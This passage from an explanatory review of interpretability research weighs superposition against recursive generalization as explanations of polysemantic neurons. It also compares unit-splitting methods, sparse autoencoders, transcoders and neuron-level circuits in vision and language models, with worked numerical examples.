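The explanations also make overlapping predictions about width. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that units in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger networks had units for many specific kinds of car. He takes this as evidence against the idea that units combine unrelated things. But the toy model's equations can also produce broad concepts. If two features always have the same strength, one number can recover both. A small network might therefore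 have a single direction for cars instead of separate ones for wheels and windscreens, since these usually appear together.

Finding polysemantic units in very wide networks also wouldn't settle whether superposition explains them. Dravid and colleagues assume that the data have a long tail of useful features, so a wider network gives more features their own units but also stores more features in mixed units. If nobody knows how many useful features there are, superposition could explain either a rise or a fall in the number of mixed units.

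Training history is more informative, but only with a strict test, because almost any two concepts can be connected after the fact. For example, lipstick can be connected to a boar, since lipstick goes on lips, lips are part of a mouth, and a boar has a mouth. To support recursive generalization, a researcher would have to show that the unit responded to the intermediate concept before the final one, and that this happens more often than for randomly paired concepts.

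### Tests in trained networks

Cammarata's strongest evidence against superposition comes from the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable units. He reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99% to 100% of the layer's units easily interpretable, without changing the size of the model or the training data. If a shortage of units had made them respond to several things, these improvements should not have been enough to fix it. He blames the original result on architectural problems that made the later layers overflow, and on weak tools that made it look worse.

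This is a good experiment because it changes a suspected cause while keeping the size fixed. The result still depends on what "easily interpretable" means, so the units should be rated by people who don't know which version each came from. The new architecture might also have relieved a real shortage by letting other layers do more of the computation. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, followed the least legible units he could find, and saw their responses spread to related things. This is direct evidence for recursive generalization in InceptionV1, but it doesn't show that every unit in a language model develops the same way.

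Cammarata also withdraws a circuit that *Zoom In* presented as superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog units, from which later units could supposedly recover it. Cammarata now says that no later unit uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit in which a feature is spread out and then recovered. This matters because Wᵀ and ReLU recover the features in the toy model, whereas a car signal that nothing recovers is of no use to the network.

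Language models have some candidates for a second case. In Pythia, adding up the activations of three units isolates "social security", although each unit also responds to unrelated phrases. But a probe found this sum, so the model may never use it. A better test would be to look for a later unit that receives input from all three and responds mainly to "social security". Ablating any one of the three should then make this response less specific.

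In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues found that most of a unit's influence came from strong activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But finding one meaning among the strong activations would not rule out superposition. If feature 1 of the pentagon lies exactly on the first axis, the first coordinate is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so anyone who looked only at strong positive activations would find a single feature.

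Removing the weak activations is a better test. With feature 1 on the axis, feature 2 has the code (0.31, 0.95). Setting the 0.31 to zero changes the outputs to 0.60 for feature 2 and 0.25 for feature 3, which is absent from the input. The pentagon therefore relies on its weak activations. Qwen's loss rose by only 2.9% without the weakest 92.2% of activations, which suggests that it relies on them much less, although in a large layer some of the errors from removing them could cancel.

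That result does not carry over to all models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured the share of units each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. It was about 7.8% in the Qwen model, where the count covered only the experts chosen for each token and left out one that is always on. The share also fell with size in the other three families of dense models, which use all their units for every token.

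However, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many units per token as the smallest. This makes a full explanation of any one output longer, but it doesn't show why units share meanings. Counting active units can't show whether a larger model applies more concepts to each token, with one unit for each, or spreads each concept over more units.

Shone and Dunlap instead tested what units write. If a feed-forward unit carried two unrelated features in superposition, its fixed outgoing weights might add both to the running list whenever either was present, and other units would have to cancel the wrong one. They found that units rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. A unit's output also keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so this finding is unlikely to depend on the point at which the output was read. The result counts against that form of superposition but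 leaves open a code in which each unit adds a small part of many features, with every part too weak to recognize until the outputs of several units are added together.

Comparing training runs hasn't distinguished the explanations either. Superposition allows many almost equally good ways to combine features, so networks with different starting weights should often end up with different mixtures, and chance pairings would differ too. Few units in GPT-2 had close counterparts in copies trained from other starting weights, which fits both explanations. But recursive generalization could produce the same result if small early differences determined which offshoots a unit developed. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same concepts through several training runs and record when each unit first responds to them.

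## Splitting a unit or replacing it with learned features

When a unit responds to several things, one option for a researcher who wants to use it in an explanation is to keep the unit and divide its activations into cases, such as "active because of a dog" and "active because of a car". Another is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to look for features that may each combine many units. Both options take extra work and can introduce mistakes, so it matters whether the units are good enough as they are.

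### Dividing a unit by what activates it

Two photographs can activate a unit equally strongly through different units in the layer below. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, used this to sort a unit's inputs. They took the 100 ImageNet images that activated unit k most and calculated how much each unit i in the layer below contributed:

Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ

The contribution of each unit in the layer below is computed as gradient times activation, applied to a unit instead of the network's output. Suppose the layer below has units for fur, snouts, wheels and windscreens. A dog might have the contributions (3, 2, 0, 0) and a car (0, 0, 4, 1), which both add up to 5. The clustering algorithm k-means sorts these lists into two groups, and the average list of each group defines a "virtual unit". A new image belongs to the virtual unit whose average is closest to its own list.

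In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, for example, unit 1381 responds to both printed letters and orcas, and PURE separated the two. To test the method on many units, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that activated the unit and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. PURE's groups were better separated than groups based on the activations of the whole layer, though the paper shows this only in plots, without a summary number. This is probably because the whole layer also reflects things that don't matter to the unit. For instance, one unit responds to vegetation on the horizon, but whole-layer activations place two of its images far apart if one shows a boat and the other an airplane.

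The algorithm returns two groups even if a unit has only one meaning, so finding two groups doesn't show that a unit is polysemantic. When Dreyer and colleagues grouped the images by CLIP similarity instead, the images in each group became much more uniform for only a few hundred of the 2,048 units. Even that count depends on how CLIP measures similarity. Unit 271 seems to respond to triangles, which occur in toy windmills and dogs' ears, but it looks polysemantic because CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs. Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 also looked polysemantic until Cammarata noticed the V shape.

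PURE leaves the network as it was, so there is no "orca" half of unit 1381 to switch off. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, turned the groups into actual subunits. They worked with the sum that a unit calculates before its activation function, where the contribution of an incoming unit is exactly its weight times its activation. Their clustering algorithm chooses the number of groups itself. They then divided each incoming weight among the subunits. If an incoming unit matters much more to one group than to the others, that group's subunit gets the whole weight. If no group or set of groups stands out, all subunits get an equal part. A unit for dogs and cars might split like this:

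| | Fur | Wheels | Shiny surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Dog subunit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Car subunit | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |

If the three incoming activations are 1, 0 and 0.4, the original sum is 2.4. The dog subunit has 2.2 and the car subunit has 0.2. These add up to 2.4, so the rest of the network receives the same number as before.

Bağcı and colleagues illustrate the method with a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. They tested it on DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, and measured a unit's coherence by how similar its most activating inputs are to each other. The coherence score rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the subunits, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 84.3%.

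The unchanged accuracy is useful, but it isn't evidence that the subunits are the right ones, because even a random division of the weights preserves the sum. The coherence score is better evidence, although both it and DUNE's groups come from the network's own representations. Three vision-language models also rated the coherence of units from 12 methods, and they ranked DUNE second and the original units ninth, which supports the result from outside the network.

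The subunits also allow more precise changes. Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits most responsible for a concept, such as "cake", in an image-captioning model. When the two methods removed the concept at comparable rates, the captions still mentioned more of the other things in the image after the researchers suppressed subunits than after they suppressed original units.

### Does a split improve predictions?

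Coherence scores depend on what the judge considers similar. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, instead tested whether splitting units makes a classifier more useful. They started with QPM, a classifier designed to be easy to follow, which assigns about five of its final units to each class and sums their activations to get the class's score. QPM has fewer final units than classes, so each unit is shared by several classes. If one unit is assigned to both gulls and sports cars, a photograph of a gull also raises the scores for sports cars.

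For each final unit, Norrenbrock and colleagues took correctly classified training images of its classes and recorded how much of each activation map in earlier layers was above zero. They compressed this record to one number per image and fitted a mixture of bell curves to the numbers, with one curve per concept. More curves always fit at least as well, so they chose the number of curves m that minimizes the Bayesian information criterion:

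BIC = (3m − 1) ln n − 2 ln L

Here n is the number of images and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curves. With 1,000 images, a second curve adds 3 ln 1,000, or 20.7, to the first term, so it is worth having only if it raises ln L by more than 10.4. Each class then keeps only the concepts that appear in enough of its images.

For a test with a known answer, QPM was trained on a mixture of 200 kinds of bird and 196 kinds of car. One final unit, for example, was used for classes of both types, and its images formed two clear groups, one of birds and one of cars. Across the network, the split never left birds and cars under the same concept. This test is easy, though, because the compression step uses the class labels to find the number that best separates the classes, and birds differ greatly from cars.

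The test on ImageNet is closer to practical use. For each photograph, the classifier returned a set of possible classes guaranteed to contain the right one 88% of the time. After the split, the sets averaged 66% of their original size. The classifier's top answer is the same by design, so the gain comes from ruling out wrong alternatives.

Much of this gain may come just from grouping similar classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues also tried a basic method that split each unit's classes into groups of similar classes, regardless of what activated the unit. On a measure of how plausible the wrong classes seem, where lower is better, QPM scored 20.46, the basic method 17.03 and MonoQPM 16.45. But on a second version of the measure, the basic method did slightly worse than no split, while MonoQPM did slightly better.

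MonoQPM found almost five concepts per unit on ImageNet, but this is weak evidence about ordinary networks. QPM assigns each final unit to about 100 ImageNet classes, and hardly any single concept could be important to all of them.

PURE, DUNE and MonoQPM all split each unit separately, which doesn't help if a concept is spread over several units. In the code for four animals, a perfect split divides unit E into a dog part and a wolf part, and unit F into a dog part and a cat part, so "dog" is still in two places. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that subunits of different units can duplicate a concept.

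### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes in all the activations of a layer at once. Its encoder turns the list of activations x into a longer list of features f, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x′ = Df + c

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, W holds the encoder's weights, and b and c are constants. Training minimizes

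loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is small if the reconstruction is accurate, and the second is small if few features are active and their values are low. The columns of D usually have a fixed length, because training could otherwise make the penalty negligible by making the feature values tiny and the columns long.

With units E and F, three features are enough for an exact reconstruction:

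dog = ReLU(1.41 × (E + F − 1)), with direction (0.71, 0.71)

wolf = ReLU(E − F), with direction (1, 0)

cat = ReLU(F − E), with direction (0, 1)

For a dog, both units are on, so the dog feature is 1.41 and the others are 0. Adding the wolf and cat directions would reconstruct the dog equally well, but the penalty would be 2λ instead of 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours a dog feature, even though no unit stands for "dog".

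A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Suppose a layer has activations of 1 and 0.2, and the autoencoder has one feature along the axis of each unit. The best values are then:

| λ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.10 |

With λ at 0.5, feature 1 loses a quarter of its strength and feature 2 disappears, whether it was noise or a weak but real signal. Some newer autoencoders keep only the k strongest features instead of penalizing their size. This avoids weakening the strong features, though someone still has to choose k.

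*Towards Monosemanticity* made the method popular in 2023. It decomposed the 512 feed-forward units of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of weights by mid-2024.

The comparison by Bağcı and colleagues shows what is lost to reconstruction error in DINOv2. All the autoencoders in the table have eight times as many features as the layer has units.

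| Method | Coherence | Variance reproduced | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 100% | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 47.8% | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 99.97% | 84.3% |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 88.6% | 82.2% |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 100% | 84.3% |

The autoencoder that reproduced nearly all the variance had less coherent features than the original units, while the autoencoders with more coherent features lost one to two points of accuracy. But the basic autoencoder did badly on both, so the results depend on the autoencoder's design as well as this trade-off. These results are for one image network, whereas researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders on language models.

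### Features that split, absorb one another or change between runs

The penalty that produces a dog feature can also hide a concept the network uses. Suppose the network uses E as "canine" and F as "pet", and doesn't use "dog" as a separate concept. The activations are the same as before, so the autoencoder learns the same three features. The feature along E's axis stays off for dogs, although dogs are canines. Researchers call this absorption, because a specific feature takes over some of the cases of a general one. Someone who ablates the supposed canine feature will see no effect on dogs, and may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't treat dogs as canines. The loss is the same whether or not the network uses "dog" as a concept, because it depends only on the activations and not on how the network uses them.

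A larger autoencoder may also split "dog" into features for specific kinds of dog, such as terriers and hounds. Autoencoders of different sizes can therefore give different lists of concepts for the same layer, with no obvious way to choose between them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that splitting and absorption can leave learned features polysemantic, the problem these features were meant to solve. Barez and colleagues also list dead features, duplicates and instability between training runs among the method's failures.

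Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. This instability is serious because the network itself stays the same from run to run. If the features were the network's real units of meaning, two autoencoders with different starting weights should find mostly the same ones. Some designs are more stable than others. When Bağcı and colleagues matched features between runs, the average similarity was 86.9% for the most stable autoencoder, which was designed for stability, and 91.7% for DUNE's subunits.

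In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) counted the transcoder features that recur across runs. A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. The table shows how many features had a close match in a second run, and how many of those also closely matched a single unit of the language model.

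| Features in the transcoder | Found again in a second run | Of these, matching a single unit |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 (about 30%) | 7,600 (78%) |
| 65,000 | 13,000 (20%) | 9,600 (74%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 (13%) | 11,100 (67%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 (8%) | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 (2%) | 10,500 (48%) |

Most features in every transcoder were specific to one run, and making the transcoder 30 times larger only about doubled the number that recurred. Shabalin and Piotrowski's conclusion that only features that match units recur summarizes the smaller transcoders well, but it is too strong for the largest, where about half of the recurring features matched no single unit. Some of those may represent real concepts spread over several units.

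### Features of a random network

Researchers usually judge learned features by how well a language model can describe them. If a good score shows that an autoencoder has found what a network learned, features from a network that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the running list of numbers in each model and in copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

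A language model wrote a description of each of 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used the description to judge whether the feature was active on highlighted tokens in a set of texts. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the areas under the ROC curve for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower, and the 2023 study of a one-layer model had also found that such scores could distinguish a trained network from a random one. The usual measures of reconstruction were also often similar for trained and random models.

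Features of a random network can have accurate descriptions because, even with random weights, a model gives the word "marble" a similar list of numbers each time it appears. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature that is active on "marble". The description "the word marble" will be correct, but it describes the input text rather than anything the network learned. In a control condition, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word fresh random numbers as input, and the scores fell almost to chance.

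They also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If p is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on one token, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A feature that is active only on "marble" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that is equally active on eight words has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise, because most features followed one or a few tokens. High entropy does not prove that a feature is abstract, however, since entropy was also high in the control condition, where the features followed nothing in particular.

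Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still find learned features in trained models. Their result is about average scores, which can't show that they have. The same check would be useful for audits of single units, such as Cammarata's.

### Circuits built from single units

If units were a poor basis for explanation, it should take many more of them than learned features to account for a behaviour. Arora and colleagues, who work at the research organisation Transluce, tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units by attribution. They then kept only the highest-ranked units, called the circuit, and set all others to their average activations. On 40 new pairs, they measured m, the model's preference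 for the correct verb over the incorrect one:

faithfulness = [m(circuit kept) − m(all ablated)] / [m(intact) − m(all ablated)]

Faithfulness is the earlier measure of sufficiency, corrected for the model's performance when every unit is set to its average. If m is 4 for the intact model, 1 with all units ablated and 3.7 with only the circuit kept, faithfulness is (3.7 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps the rest, so its best value is 0.

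Both measures were close to perfect with about 200 units, a tiny share of the roughly 460,000 feed-forward units the model has at every token. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same faithfulness.

Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used the output of the feed-forward block, where each number already mixes all the units of the layer. Using the units' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method, a form of relevance propagation called RelP, closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

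A small circuit can still be hard for people to understand, because each of the 200 units could respond to many other things in other sentences. Arora and colleagues therefore also examined how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used attribution to identify 257 units, then picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups that Anthropic researchers had found with learned features in a different model.

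Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" units, for instance, the model named capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" unit made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence that the chosen units do roughly what their descriptions suggest. But the 23 units are only 9% of the circuit, and they had the clearest descriptions. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

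### Are learned features still needed?

One reason units and features can produce such similar circuits is that many features are close copies of units. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its incoming and outgoing weights both point in nearly the same directions as those of one unit. Across 13 public transcoders, neuron features made up about half of all feature activations in late layers. In Gemma 3, that share rose from 57.9% in the smallest model to 82.8% in the largest. Part of that rise is unsurprising, because the transcoders had the same number of features in each model, while larger models had more units to copy.

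The copies are not exact. A neuron feature is typically active only about a third as often as its unit, on a subset of the same inputs, so the transcoder has in effect added a threshold to the unit. This may explain why they found units about as coherent as transcoder features when they looked at the inputs that activated each most strongly, but noticeably less coherent when they sampled from the whole range of activations.

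Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how well units can stand in for a whole layer. For each token, they kept only the strongest activations, around 50, and set the rest to zero. This changed the model's predictions more than a transcoder did, but less once they added a trained linear correction to the layer's output. Even with the correction, the units reproduced the layer's output less accurately than the transcoder, so some of what transcoders reproduce seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. Without the correction, the units would have done worse on both measures, so this is not a test of unmodified units against learned features.

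Those who prefer units can therefore argue that some behaviour depends on few of them, that their strong activations are often as coherent as those of learned features, and that they are part of the network rather than an approximation of it. But the evidence doesn't yet show that units are enough for a complete explanation. Units have been compared directly with autoencoder features mainly on short sentences with a fixed structure, and the evidence from transcoders is less relevant because transcoders are trained for a different task.

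Those who prefer learned features have the stronger case when no single unit matches a concept. In early layers, for example, few transcoder features match units. Two-word phrases are another example. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of them and found the best feature and the best unit for each. The units separated the phrases from other text almost perfectly, with an average ROC area of 0.988, but that score is misleading for rare concepts, as with the dog unit earlier. In the text that activated each choice most, the feature was active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the unit almost never was. Having more units helps, but even in Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more of them, only 20.1% of the phrases had a matching unit.
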